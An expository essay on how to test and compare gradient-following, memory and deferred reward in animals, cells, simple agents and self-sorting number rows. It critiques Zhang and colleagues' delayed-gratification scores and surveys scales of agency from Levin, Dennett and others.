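A cuttlefish can learn that a symbol on a door means shrimp will be available in two minutes, but a worm that relies on its average intake would not wait for a single better meal, however clearly a tester signalled it. So far, experiments have shown only that worms turn down poor food after eating rich food. To test whether they can do more, a tester could place a rich patch where worms reach it only after leaving a poor one, then check whether they leave sooner when a signal indicates that the rich patch is there.

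### When it is better not to wait

Miller and colleagues point out that an animal that waits loses time for other activities, and that the food may disappear, a rival may take it or a predator may cut the wait short. Suppose a rat can have two pellets now or four in 12 seconds, with a 10 per cent chance of losing the four in each second. The probability that the four will still be there is 0.9¹² = 0.28, so waiting yields 1.1 pellets on average and the rat should take the two. If the risk is only 2 per cent per second, waiting yields 3.1 pellets on average and is the better choice.

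In the riskier case, a rat that values later food as much as immediate food will behave exactly like an impatient rat with a discount factor of 0.9. If the rat does not know the rate of loss, and its estimates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance that the food is still there after D seconds is 1/(1 + kD), which matches Mazur's curve. But this would not explain a preference reversal in a rat that can see both rewards, because the rat would lower its estimate of the risk as long as neither disappeared, and its preference would stay the same.

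Miller and colleagues cite a study by Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin in which children didn't wait as long for a treat in an unreliable environment as in a reliable one. If a child has learned that promised treats don't arrive, it makes sense to eat the first marshmallow rather than wait for a second.

Waiting may also be a greater burden for some animals than for others. Beran describes Jeffrey Stevens's comparison of 13 primate species, in which a combined measure of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range predicted how long a species would wait, but group size and relative brain size did not. This is possibly because small animals use energy faster for their size, so a delay that a chimpanzee hardly notices may be a burden for a marmoset.

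A low score can mean that the system can't wait or that it has a good reason not to. To tell these apart, the tester can deliver the larger reward every time for one group and only half the time for another. If the first group learns to wait longer than the second, the system can wait and adjusts to the risk. If the first group still takes the smaller reward after many trials, the tester should shorten the delay to a second or two and try a different food. If the system still never waits, but clearly prefers the larger reward when there is no delay, it probably can't wait.

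## Testing whether a move away from the goal is a strategy

A detour also defers a reward, because the system gives up being close to its goal for a while, as Romeo does when he walks along the wall away from Juliet. But a system that wanders at random will also sometimes move away from its goal, and may eventually reach it. A tester therefore has to show that the system moves away more often when something blocks the direct path, and that these moves lead to a better position than the one it left.

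### Backward steps with and without a wall

On the grid with the cup-shaped wall, the agent with one stored bit meets both conditions. Without the wall, it reaches the food in six steps and never moves away from it. With the wall, it reaches the food in 16 steps, five of which increase its distance from the food. The share of steps away from the food rises from 0 to 31 per cent.

A random walker can appear to meet the first condition too. Suppose it is at (2,0) and there is no wall. A step east brings it closer to the food, and a step north, south or west takes it further away, so three steps in four are backward. If we put the wall back, it can no longer go east, and the share of backward steps from that cell rises from 75 to 100 per cent, although the walker chooses its moves the same way as before. Obstacles tend to have this effect because most of the moves they block are towards the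 goal.

The tester should therefore compare the system with a random walker that faces the same obstacle. The one-bit agent gets out of the cup every time, whereas a random walker taking five steps gets out only about once in 340 tries.

### Clear and opaque barriers

*The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reports that researchers have given detour tasks to at least 96 species. In one of the first tasks, dogs saw their owner through a window and had to go round by the door to reach them. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later put food behind a wire fence. Dogs and chimpanzees usually went round the fence, while chickens often tried to go straight through. In later experiments, chicks only a few days old made detours, so Köhler's result does not show that chickens lack the ability.

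An animal may fail a detour test because it can't find the way round the barrier or because it can't resist heading straight for the food. To find out which, the tester uses two barriers of the same shape, one clear and one opaque. Many species, including cats, dogs, mice and human infants, do better with the opaque one. If an animal walks round the opaque barrier and pushes against the clear one, it can find a route but lacks inhibition, the ability to hold back a direct approach. Moving the food further from the barrier also makes the detour easier, as one would expect if the sight of nearby food draws the animal forward.

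However, an animal that has never met glass may not know that a clear barrier is solid, and will then walk into it without any failure of inhibition. The tester should let the animal get used to the material first.

A score on one barrier may not carry over to another. Tjøstheim and colleagues cite an experiment in which wolves got round a V-shaped fence faster than dogs and spent less time pushing at it, but dogs did better at reaching into a transparent cylinder from the side. A single trial can also be misleading. When Tjøstheim and colleagues ran their simplest simulated agent 15 times with no inhibition, it spent between 7 and 111 seconds at the barrier, even though the trials differed only in small random ways.

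### When the goal goes out of sight

An animal that can see the food throughout a detour doesn't have to remember where the food is, so to test route memory, the experimenter lets the animal see the goal at the start and hides it during the detour. Kabadayi and colleagues describe experiments in which octopuses saw a reward behind a barrier, then had to enter an opaque corridor and choose between two exits, only one of which led to the reward. The octopuses chose correctly in about three out of four trials.

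An octopus that guessed would be right half the time, so the number of trials matters. It would get at least three out of four right about 31 per cent of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 only about 2 per cent of the time.

Jumping spiders faced a similar choice. From its starting point, a spider could see a goal on top of a pole too far away to jump to. To reach it, the spider had to turn away, walk down to where it could no longer see the goal, and pick one of two routes. Kabadayi and colleagues report that the spiders were often highly successful.

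Some biologists think the spider chooses its route before it sets off on such a detour, using a memory of where the goal is. Others think the route emerges step by step as the animal scans its surroundings or follows walls. An experiment with robots, copied from one with chicks, showed that the second explanation can work. Each robot "saw" the goal, turned away and entered one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. The robots had no map and no record of the goal's position, but 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment, about as many as the chicks. If the robots had been guessing, a result that good would be expected about once in 56,000 runs of the experiment. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that an animal remembers the goal's location, although the result does not show how chicks solve it.

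Behaviour at the point of choice may be more informative. Rats at a junction sometimes stop and look back and forth before they pick a path. During these pauses, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, represent places ahead of the rat. The pauses mostly occur when the problem is new and disappear with practice. For this reason, Kabadayi and colleagues advise against repeated trials when the goal goes out of sight. Practice also lets an animal repeat a route from habit, even one it first found by accident.

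### A row of numbers that sorts itself

Zhang and colleagues looked for detours in a much simpler system, a row of 100 numbers in random order. In an ordinary sorting program, one controller sees the whole row and moves the numbers until they are in order. Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which each number, which they call a cell, runs its own copy of a sorting rule. They used three rules:

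- In bubble sort, a cell changes places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller.
- In insertion sort, a cell changes places only with a larger left neighbour, and only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- In selection sort, each cell has a target place, which is at first the far left. If the number there is larger, the two change places. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

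The obstacles are "frozen" cells, which stand for damaged ones. Some never start a swap but can be moved by their neighbours, and others cannot move at all.

Under the rules, no cell checks whether a swap took place or whether the row is better sorted than before. Levin confirms this in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, where he also says that the algorithms back away from a frozen cell, go around it and "have a little horizon".

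Zhang and colleagues measure disorder by counting the cells that are smaller than the cell to their left. They call it delayed gratification when this count gets worse and then improves. The score is the size of the improvement divided by the size of the setback before it. These are the averages over 100 runs when each cell runs its own rule:

| Frozen cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
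| Bubble sort | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion sort | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Selection sort had the highest scores of the three, but they showed no clear trend as the number of frozen cells grew.

Zhang and colleagues saw that a random walker would also earn a score. They answer that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when more cells are frozen, so the backtracking depends on the obstacle. By the same reasoning, selection sort's high scores are not evidence of a strategy.

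The scores are weaker evidence than this argument needs. The increase for insertion sort is only 8 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues report significance tests for the differences between algorithms but not for the increase with damage. The score is also the ratio of a gain to the setback before it, so it can rise when there is less backtracking. A setback of 2 followed by a gain of 4 scores 2, while a setback of 1 followed by the same gain scores 4. A score below 1 means the gain did not make up for the setback. At face value, bubble sort regained only about a quarter to a third of what it had just lost, and made most of its progress at other times.

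### Counting neighbours and counting pairs

A more basic problem is that whether a step counts as backward depends on how one measures disorder. In the row 3 4 1 2, only one pair of neighbours is out of order, 4 and 1. Swapping them gives 3 1 4 2, which has two such pairs (3 and 1, 4 and 2), so the swap is a step backward by the neighbour count.

Computer scientists more often count inversions, all the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The row 3 4 1 2 has four inversions, because 3 and 4 both come before 1 and 2. After the swap it has three, so by this count the swap moved the row closer to being sorted.

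The same is true of every swap in bubble sort. Suppose a and b are neighbours, with a on the left and larger than b. Every other number in the row is either to the left of both or to the right of both, and it stays there when a and b change places. The swap therefore corrects the order of a and b and leaves every other pair's order unchanged, so the number of inversions falls by exactly one.

Whether a swap raises the neighbour count depends on x, the number just before a, and y, the number just after b. The swap changes the order from x a b y to x b a y. This corrects the middle pair, but it creates a new error on the left if x lies between b and a in value, and another on the right if y does. The neighbour count therefore rises by one if both x and y lie between b and a, stays the same if only one does, and falls by one if neither does. In a freshly shuffled row, these cases have probabilities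 of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so about one possible swap in six would look like a step backward before anything has been frozen.

The proof for inversions also covers insertion sort, because it too swaps only neighbours that are out of order. A row of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average half of them start in the wrong order, so bubble sort and insertion sort should each need about 2,475 swaps. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 and 2,483 respectively, as close as one would expect from 100 random rows. Selection sort needed only about 1,096, because a swap between distant cells can remove many inversions at once.

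Bubble sort and insertion sort follow a gradient when progress is measured by inversions. Every swap lowers the inversion count, and the row stops changing when no permitted swap is left. Frozen cells can prevent swaps but can't make a swap add an inversion, so the count never rises, no matter how many cells are frozen.

### What a frozen cell does to the row

Zhang and colleagues' remaining finding, that the scores grew with damage, rules out a system that backtracks at the same rate whatever is in its way. But the random walker at the wall also took more backward steps without changing how it chose them. A frozen cell may affect the row similarly, by changing which swaps can happen and when.

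In bubble sort, nothing can get past a frozen cell, so the numbers on each side sort themselves separately. The frozen cell usually ends up smaller than its left neighbour and larger than its right one. If it is in a random place in a row of 100, the expected number of errors at the end is 1.90, close to the average of 1.91 that Zhang and colleagues report. The row has stopped at a local optimum instead of going around the obstacle.

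A frozen cell that its neighbours can move is hardly an obstacle to bubble sort at all. If there is only one, every swap can still take place, because the other cell can start it. Zhang and colleagues found that these rows always ended up fully sorted. But the frozen cell can still affect the order in which swaps happen, and this is enough to create or remove a backward step. Here bubble sort starts twice from 4 3 1 2:

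| Swaps so far | First run | Neighbours out of order | Second run | Neighbours out of order | Inversions in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 3 1 2 | 2 | 4 3 1 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 4 1 2 | 1 | 4 1 3 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 1 4 2 | 2 | 4 1 2 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 3 4 2 | 1 | 1 4 2 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both runs follow the rule and take five swaps, but only the first has a setback by the neighbour count. The first run begins by swapping 4 and 3, and the second begins by swapping 3 and 1. If the 1 is frozen, only the 3 can start their swap, so that swap is likely to happen later and the row is more likely to take the first path. The row would then score higher with a damaged cell, even though no cell had responded to the damage.

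It is not known whether effects of this kind account for the whole increase, but a fairly easy test could settle the question. A program could pick at random among the permitted swaps, with zero to three frozen cells, and calculate the same score. If its score rises as much as bubble sort's, the increase comes from the frozen cells and not from how the sorting rule responds to them.

In selection sort, cells can jump over a frozen cell, one that cannot move, so deferred reward is not needed to explain how they get past it. With one frozen cell, selection sort's rows ended with an average of 1.0 errors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate going around a frozen cell with a number 3 whose target is the third place. The cell there is frozen, so the 3 goes to the fourth place instead, and the row becomes less sorted until 5 and 6 have swapped places. Only selection sort gives cells a target place,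 so this example, the clearest of a detour, comes from the rule whose scores showed no trend.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lack of monitoring may be an advantage, since an algorithm that checked how sorted the row was might not allow a backward step. They are right if the algorithm checks the neighbour count. A version of bubble sort that skipped any swap that made this count worse would get stuck at 3 4 1 2, because the only available swap is a backward one. But a version that checked inversions would never have to skip a swap. The example shows that the neighbour count is a poor guide to sorting, and gives no reason to think that the backward step is a sacrifice for a later gain.

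One result doesn't depend on whether a move away from the goal is a strategy. When some cells were frozen, rows in which each cell ran its own rule ended with fewer errors than rows sorted by a central controller. This is evidence of robustness, which is useful even in a system that never takes a detour.

### Criticism and replication

Public criticism has mostly been about a different finding. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules in one row, cells with the same rule tended to gather during sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. Brett Hall (2026) discussed the work on a podcast, in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*. In a forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim summarises the objection, arguing that once each number acts by its own rule, one is studying a system of many interacting agents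 rather than the original algorithm, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns.

This is a reasonable objection to calling the clustering a hidden property of familiar algorithms. It is a weaker objection to the delayed-gratification scores, because Zhang and colleagues found the same upward trend in the traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort, where a central controller makes all the moves. The choice of measure is a more serious problem for those scores, and it affects both versions.

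An independent web page, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors watch a re-creation of the sorting rows, including ones with frozen cells, but watching can't settle what the backward steps mean. To settle that, someone would have to repeat the runs, record every swap and score each one by both neighbours and inversions. This would not take much work, because Zhang and colleagues have published their code.

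### Choosing a measure of progress

The tester needs to choose the measure of progress before running the trials with an obstacle, because someone who tries several measures afterwards can often make backtracking appear or disappear. In the sorting rows, switching the measure from neighbours to pairs was enough to do this.

The measure of closeness to the goal should ignore the obstacle. True walking distance on the grid counts the steps that remain, so it makes any successful detour look like steady progress. Smell strength is a better measure there, because the agent has to move toward weaker smell to get out of the cup.

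The measure should also match what the system follows when nothing is in its way. To check this, the tester can run the system without an obstacle and see whether it improves on the measure at nearly every step. The one-bit agent passes, since its distance from the food falls at all six steps. Bubble sort fails when the tester counts neighbours, because it already scores 0.24 with no frozen cells. It passes when the tester counts inversions, and adding frozen cells then produces no backward steps.

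After adding the obstacle, the tester should report the number of backward moves, the size of each setback and the system's final position, because a single ratio doesn't show these. The same figures for a random mover facing the same obstacle show how much of the backtracking the obstacle causes by itself.

With animals, the hard part is finding out what they are following. If the tester measures straight-line distance to the food, a dog that walks away from food behind a fence seems to be taking a detour. But if the smell is drifting round the end of the fence, the dog may be moving towards a stronger smell at every step. Sealing the food in a clear, airtight box would remove the smell and leave only the sight of the food, which the dog has to turn away from to get round the fence.

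## Combining the test results into a grade

The tests give results in different units. *E. coli* compares attractant levels over four seconds, 23 of 24 slime moulds escaped a trap, and cuttlefish waited up to 130 seconds for a shrimp. A grade has to combine such results, and several existing scales offer ways to do it. But the scales measure different things, so a system can score high on one and low on another.

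### What the existing scales rank

Levin's axis of persuadability ranks systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. It has four waypoints. Changing a mechanical clock means rebuilding part of it. Changing a thermostat, a simple homeostatic circuit, only requires knowing how to reset its target. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards and punishments, and a good argument can change a human's. To place a system on the axis, an engineer compares how much control each method gives with the effort and knowledge it needs. For example, Levin and Resnik cite a 24-hour treatment that led to a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate. Such a large effect from a small input suggests that the tissue controls most of the regrowth itself.

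Levin and Resnik's own scale is a list of 26 characteristics of intelligence, which starts with persistence and plasticity and ends with morality. Roughly, the more of them a system has, the more intelligent it is, and only persistence and plasticity are compulsory. The list is hard to turn into a score. A plain count would include the same ability more than once, because diversity (having several ways to reach a goal), ingenuity (choosing a method to suit the circumstances) and problem-solving overlap. The order can't serve as a ranking either, because consciousness comes eleventh and delayed gratification seventeenth, which would mean that a cuttlefish had to be conscious before it could delay gratification.

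The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranks minds by where their trial and error takes place. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes a tower with four floors:

- Darwinian creatures are born with a fixed design, and natural selection does the testing by eliminating bad designs.
- Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures try out actions in some kind of inner model first, so a bad idea can fail without harming them.
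- Gregorian creatures also think with tools that others have designed, above all words.

*Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) calls all four types deliberate caricatures and gives an example that falls between types. A rat that gets sick after eating something can learn from that one experience to avoid the food's smell. This spares the rat further dangerous trials, as an inner model would, but the rat relies so heavily on smell that it is easy to trick.

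*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) rates what it calls functional agency in three columns. Action generation can be reactive, stateful (based on a running summary of the situation) or epistemic (based on flexible knowledge and beliefs). The outcome model can hold correlations, the effects of the system's own actions, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. Adaptation ranges from adjusting to the context, to updating the system's own parameters, to rethinking how it learns. A thermostat is reactive and has nothing in the other two columns, while a human has the highest level in all three.

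The three capacities fall in different places on these scales:

| Scale | Gradient-following | Memory | Deferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's axis | Roughly the homeostatic circuit | Trainable animal | No waypoint of its own |
| Levin and Resnik's list | Sensation | Learning, or information processing for brief traces | Delayed gratification |
| Dennett's creatures | Darwinian, if inborn | Skinnerian, if the system remembers which actions paid off | Any floor |
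| Miehling and colleagues' table | Reactive, or stateful in a system like *E. coli* | Stateful action, and adaptation | No column of its own |

Systems on any of Dennett's floors can defer reward. A roundworm may leave thin food because of an inborn rule, a rat may learn by practice that the slow lever gives more pellets, and an ape might work out in advance that waiting will bring a larger reward. The floor describes how a system came to wait, but a designer who needs a machine to wait ten minutes also has to know how long it can wait.

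### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a single number for how much better a system does than chance. They call it search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy the system uses to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average for a random walker in the same problem space, with the same constraints and the same time or energy per move. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and one that is a hundred times as efficient has a K of 2. If a task has two independent stages, their K values add up.

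One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples is a *Dictyostelium* cell that crawls 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, towards a chemical signal. They put its time at 100 seconds. A random walker covers a distance L in roughly L²/D, where D measures how quickly random movement spreads cells out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, this takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which makes the real cell 150 to 200 times as efficient, with a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula, L²/2D, halves the random walker's time and lowers K by 0.3. The cell's speed affects K more. *Dictyostelium* usually crawls at about 10 micrometres per minute, which would make the trip last ten minutes and reduce K to about 1.5.

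The choice of problem space makes a much larger difference in their other example, the planarian that grows a new head in barium. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 coding sequences were either more or less active than usual in the new head, though perhaps only a handful of them matter. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume the worm has to find the right ten of the 2,700, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 37 days, so K is about 21.

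If the worm needed only five of the 2,700, the same calculation would give a K of about 9. If it had to find ten among all 138,026 sequences, K would be about 38. The worm does the same thing in each case. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that such choices shift the score, and see it as an advantage of K that researchers have to state them. That is a good reason to publish the assumptions with the score, but scores of 21 and 2 still give little basis for ranking the worm above the amoeba.

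A high K also doesn't show that the system is doing anything. A speck of dust one micrometre across, in a current of one micrometre per second, drifts 100 micrometres in 100 seconds. In still water, random jostling would take about 23,000 seconds to move it that far, so the speck's K is about 2.4, slightly higher than the amoeba's. If the random walker used for comparison drifts in the same current, the speck's K falls to about 0. A tester therefore has to rule out drift before calculating K.

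The same system can score very differently on two tasks. On the grid without a wall, the gradient-follower reaches the food in six steps, far sooner than a random walker would. With the cup-shaped wall it never arrives, so its cost is infinite and its K is minus infinity. (This assumes a fence around the grid, because on an endless plane the random walker's average time is infinite too.)

Chis-Ciure and Levin's description of a problem space also includes a horizon, the number of steps a system looks ahead. They estimate this horizon, which seems close to deferred reward, from physical delays rather than behaviour. The amoeba gets a horizon of about one step, because its signal takes about a third of a second to diffuse across the cell and they set each step at 0.3 seconds. The planarian gets about 22,000 one-second steps, because one phase of its stem cells' division cycle lasts six hours.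 By this reasoning, a worm whose cells divided more slowly would look further ahead, so a waiting or detour test is better evidence about deferred reward.

### A ladder or a profile

The advantage of a ladder is that the highest rung a system reaches is enough to describe it, if each capacity depends on the ones below. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan believed that reason depends on intelligence and intelligence on instinct. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) matches instinct to Dennett's Darwinian creatures, intelligence to his Skinnerian creatures, and reason to both his Popperian and Gregorian creatures.

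Three pass-or-fail tests have eight possible combinations of results. A ladder that runs from gradient-following through memory to deferred reward allows only four of them: passing none, the first only, the first two, or all three. Other combinations occur. A lift remembers which buttons people have pressed but doesn't follow a gradient. The agent on the grid with a ready-made table of moves defers reward but has neither of the other two capacities.

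Even when a system fits the ladder, its rung can be misleading. The transformer agents in the T-maze had ample memory but failed to learn the one step back to the cue. Rats remember what each lever does, yet they usually wait only seconds for a larger reward. The order of the rungs is doubtful too. Chis-Ciure and Levin quote the biologist Lars Chittka, who points out that the same neural circuits can support both simple association and rule learning, and that it is unclear which evolved first. Levin also says his axis does not represent evolutionary progress.

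Whether a profile with separate columns is useful depends on which columns are chosen. Miehling and colleagues rate a thermostat, a language model, a self-driving car, a robotic gripper and a human, and in that order each happens to be rated at least as high in every column as the one before. The gripper is rated above the language model because it updates its own parameters after success or failure and models the effects of its grip, while no column records how many different tasks a system can do.

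A profile for the three capacities should give amounts and conditions, and distinguish a failed test from a missing one. The results reported so far give these entries:

| System | Gradient-following | Memory | Deferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes, keeping up with a source at up to about 2 micrometres per second | About 4 seconds while swimming | None shown; crosses between peaks by chance |
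| Slime mould *Physarum* | Yes, towards sugar | Slime trail on a clean surface; 96 per cent escaped with it, 33 per cent when other slime masked it | Detour out of a U-shaped trap; no waiting test |
| Cuttlefish | No test | Learned which marker meant food, and relearned after a switch | Waited 50 to 130 seconds for better prey (six animals) |

A ladder would automatically give the cuttlefish a pass in gradient-following because it waited for its reward, even though nobody in these experiments tested it for gradient-following. The profile marks that ability as untested, and new evidence can be added later. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports that cuttlefish seem to keep track of what they have eaten, where and when, which would extend the entry for memory.

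### Morgan's Canon

The profile records what a system did, but people disagree about what they may conclude from it. One can say that a cuttlefish waited 130 seconds without saying that it expected a shrimp. Under Morgan's Canon, which C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. For example, Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog had first lifted the latch by accident, and the trick became a habit, so the dog need not have understood latches.

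The best argument for the Canon is that impressive behaviour often turns out to have a simple cause. Dennett describes an experiment in which beavers heard recordings of running water and plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Someone who had seen them only at a dam might have thought they were planning to hold back water. Dennett argues that nature is full of such competence without comprehension, so researchers should start by assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension. Clatterbuck adds that, given the right experience and inborn structure, few if any actions require sophisticated thought. The robots that matched chicks on a detour task without using a map are an example.

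Assuming the least could mean assuming the fewest mental processes or the fewest evolutionary changes, and these may lead to different explanations. If chimpanzees and humans behave alike, the explanation that both inherited the same ability may require fewer evolutionary changes, even if it credits chimpanzees with more mental processes. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

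The simpler explanation is also not automatically a null hypothesis. In statistics, researchers must reject the null hypothesis before claiming an effect, and they can calculate how surprising the data would be if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no such calculation supports a general preference for simple minds, so anyone who favours a simple explanation has to give reasons. One good reason is that the species is already known to have the simpler ability, which is why the running average is a fair explanation for the roundworm that refuses thin food.

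### The cost of underestimating

Levin and Resnik reject Morgan's Canon as a bias towards low estimates, just as they reject animism as a bias towards high ones. They want experiments to decide which tools, from physics to behavioural science, give the most prediction and control. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* calls one kind of low estimate anthropectomy, which means withholding human qualities from animals, typically without sound justification. In medicine, such an error could waste years if a tissue can learn but researchers try to control its cells one by one instead of training it.

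Suppose a failed attempt to train a tissue wastes one week, and never trying when training would have worked wastes 49 weeks. If p is the probability that training works, trying is worthwhile when 49p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 2 per cent. A researcher can therefore have good reason to try training while thinking that it will almost certainly fail. The time that could be lost by underestimating a tissue is a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't make the tissue any more likely to have the capacity.

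Levin and Resnik accept that complicated behaviour is not enough, and that a researcher has to intervene and see how the system copes. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 2*, Levin applies this to the plants that recolonised Mount St. Helens after its eruption. He makes no claim about how intelligent they are collectively, because someone would first have to test them for abilities such as delayed gratification and associative conditioning. But he says he "absolutely" thinks there is agency there, without waiting for such experiments.

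### Whether useful words show that a mind is present

A boat has no wants, but a sailor may predict its behaviour well by saying that it wants to turn into the wind. Critics make a similar point about cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin report the philosopher Fred Adams's objection that biologists stretch words like "memory" and "decision" beyond their proper meaning. He holds that cognition requires representations that are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong.

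Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another experiment on planarians. A drug that changes the voltages across a worm's cells leaves it with one head and a normal body. But if someone then cuts out its middle, that piece grows into a two-headed worm, and its descendants do the same after later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore stores what the worm will build if injured, which can differ from its current body.

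This shows that the worm has a stored target that an experimenter can rewrite. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 also stores a state that does not yet exist, so a stored target is not enough to satisfy Adams. The desert ant that someone has moved comes closer, because its running total points to a nest that is not there. An animal that noticed such an error and corrected its record, rather than just searching at random, would be even better evidence.

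The philosopher Carrie Figdor has a different objection, that a mental function can't be separated from the body and evolutionary history that produce it. Birds and insects both fly, but knowing how a feather grows doesn't help us understand an insect's wing. The word "memory" may likewise cover mechanisms with little in common. Drugs that impair lasting memory in animals speed up habituation in *Stentor*, which supports Figdor's caution. If many discoveries about animal memory also applied to cells, her objection would be weaker.

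Chis-Ciure and Levin concede part of the critics' point. They treat mental descriptions as claims about which methods work on a system, and say that these depend on the observer. On this view, the biologist's phrase is more useful than the sailor's if researchers who treat a tissue as trainable keep predicting results that others miss. Levin and Resnik admit that this kind of success may take decades to recognise. A definition is unlikely to settle the matter sooner, since Facchin (2023) argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that nobody can currently give a set of conditions that picks out all and only cases of cognition.

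### Reserving agency for deliberation

Some philosophers and physicists use "agency" only for systems that deliberate. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. A thermostat does not meet this definition because it does not compare actions. In their example, a person decides whether to walk to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3 on average. The person should take the bus if it is worth more than −3.

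Adlam and colleagues do not claim that their definition of agency is the only proper one. Their best argument is that deliberation makes a practical difference. A system could in principle look up the right action for every situation in a table, but in a complex world the table would be impossibly large. They cite a proof that any system able to carry out long tasks in complex environments must, in effect, contain an accurate predictive model. A bacterium that follows one gradient does not carry out such tasks, so the proof gives no reason to think it has such a model.

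Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, take a middle position. They also tie agency to modelling, but at the lowest level a system only has to sort what it receives into categories and use the result in later interactions. Systems at higher levels draw on stored patterns, and at still higher levels on simulated futures. Even four electrons could meet the minimum, so on this account a system's level matters much more than whether it counts as an agent.

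The line between deliberation and simpler choice may be gradual. Clatterbuck asks how a Popperian creature chooses among the actions it tests in its head, since none has yet led to reward or punishment. Dennett suggests that the simplest such creatures rank options without calculation, by the immediate good or bad feeling each one arouses.

A tester can look for an inner model by changing the value of an outcome without letting the system practise. Suppose a cuttlefish has learned that one symbol means shrimp after a delay, and it waits for the shrimp instead of taking prawn immediately. Before the next trial, the tester feeds it shrimp until it refuses more, and checks that it still eats prawn. If it takes the prawn immediately on the first trial after this, its earlier waiting probably depended on what it expected to get. If it still waits for the shrimp and then leaves it uneaten, it was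 more likely following a habit.

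## Deciding what a system can be left to do without supervision

A designer can use a profile to decide which parts of a job to hand over. The starting point for comparison is passive material, such as brick or steel. Blackiston and colleagues note that engineers can depend on it only to keep its shape and other physical properties, so they have to arrange everything else. Each capacity takes over some of that work:

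| What the system can do | What the designer can stop doing | What the designer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its shape | Supporting each part | Place and join every part, and repair damage |
| Follow a gradient | Steering | Provide a signal that improves all the way to the goal, and remove traps |
| Use memory | Repeating instructions | Choose the lessons, protect the record and retrain the system when conditions change |
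| Defer reward | Clearing a path on which every step is an improvement | Choose the right distant goal, and make it worth the delay |

These entries hold only within the limits found in testing. For example, a designer could lead *E. coli* with a moving source of attractant, but only at speeds up to about 2 micrometres per second.

The designer can sometimes calculate how far an agent will go for a deferred reward. On the grid, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 will pass up a crumb worth 1 for a meal worth 4 if the meal is no more than 27 steps away. To get the agent to go for a meal 40 steps away, the designer would have to raise the meal's value to about 8 or remove the crumb.

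A system that keeps a record of the past can't always be trained. *Material-Based Intelligence* (Baulin, Füchslin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive memory, which only records an event, from active memory, which shapes what the material does next. A scratch on a surface is passive memory. A designer can read it to find out what happened but can't use it to train the surface.

Levin (2024) argues in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* that as systems become more capable, an engineer needs to know more about their memories and how they make decisions. He compares a bowling ball with a mouse on the same bumpy landscape. The shape of the ground is enough to predict the ball's path, but predicting the mouse's path requires knowing what the mouse has learned about the ground and what it wants.

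### Building with cells

Levin calls living cells an "agential material". He means that they act by themselves and tend towards certain states, so the best way to build with them includes shaping their behaviour. By contrast, most synthetic "smart" materials still respond in fixed ways to particular triggers, according to Baulin and colleagues. For example, a composite might change stiffness at a certain temperature.

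Xenobots, small moving bodies made of frog embryo cells, are the best-known attempt to build machines from such a material. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) made the first ones from designs that a computer program had evolved in simulation. They let separated frog cells clump together, carved the clumps into shape by hand with forceps and a fine hot wire, and added heart muscle to drive them. Six xenobots built to one design moved in the direction the simulation predicted and, also as predicted, travelled less far when upside down.

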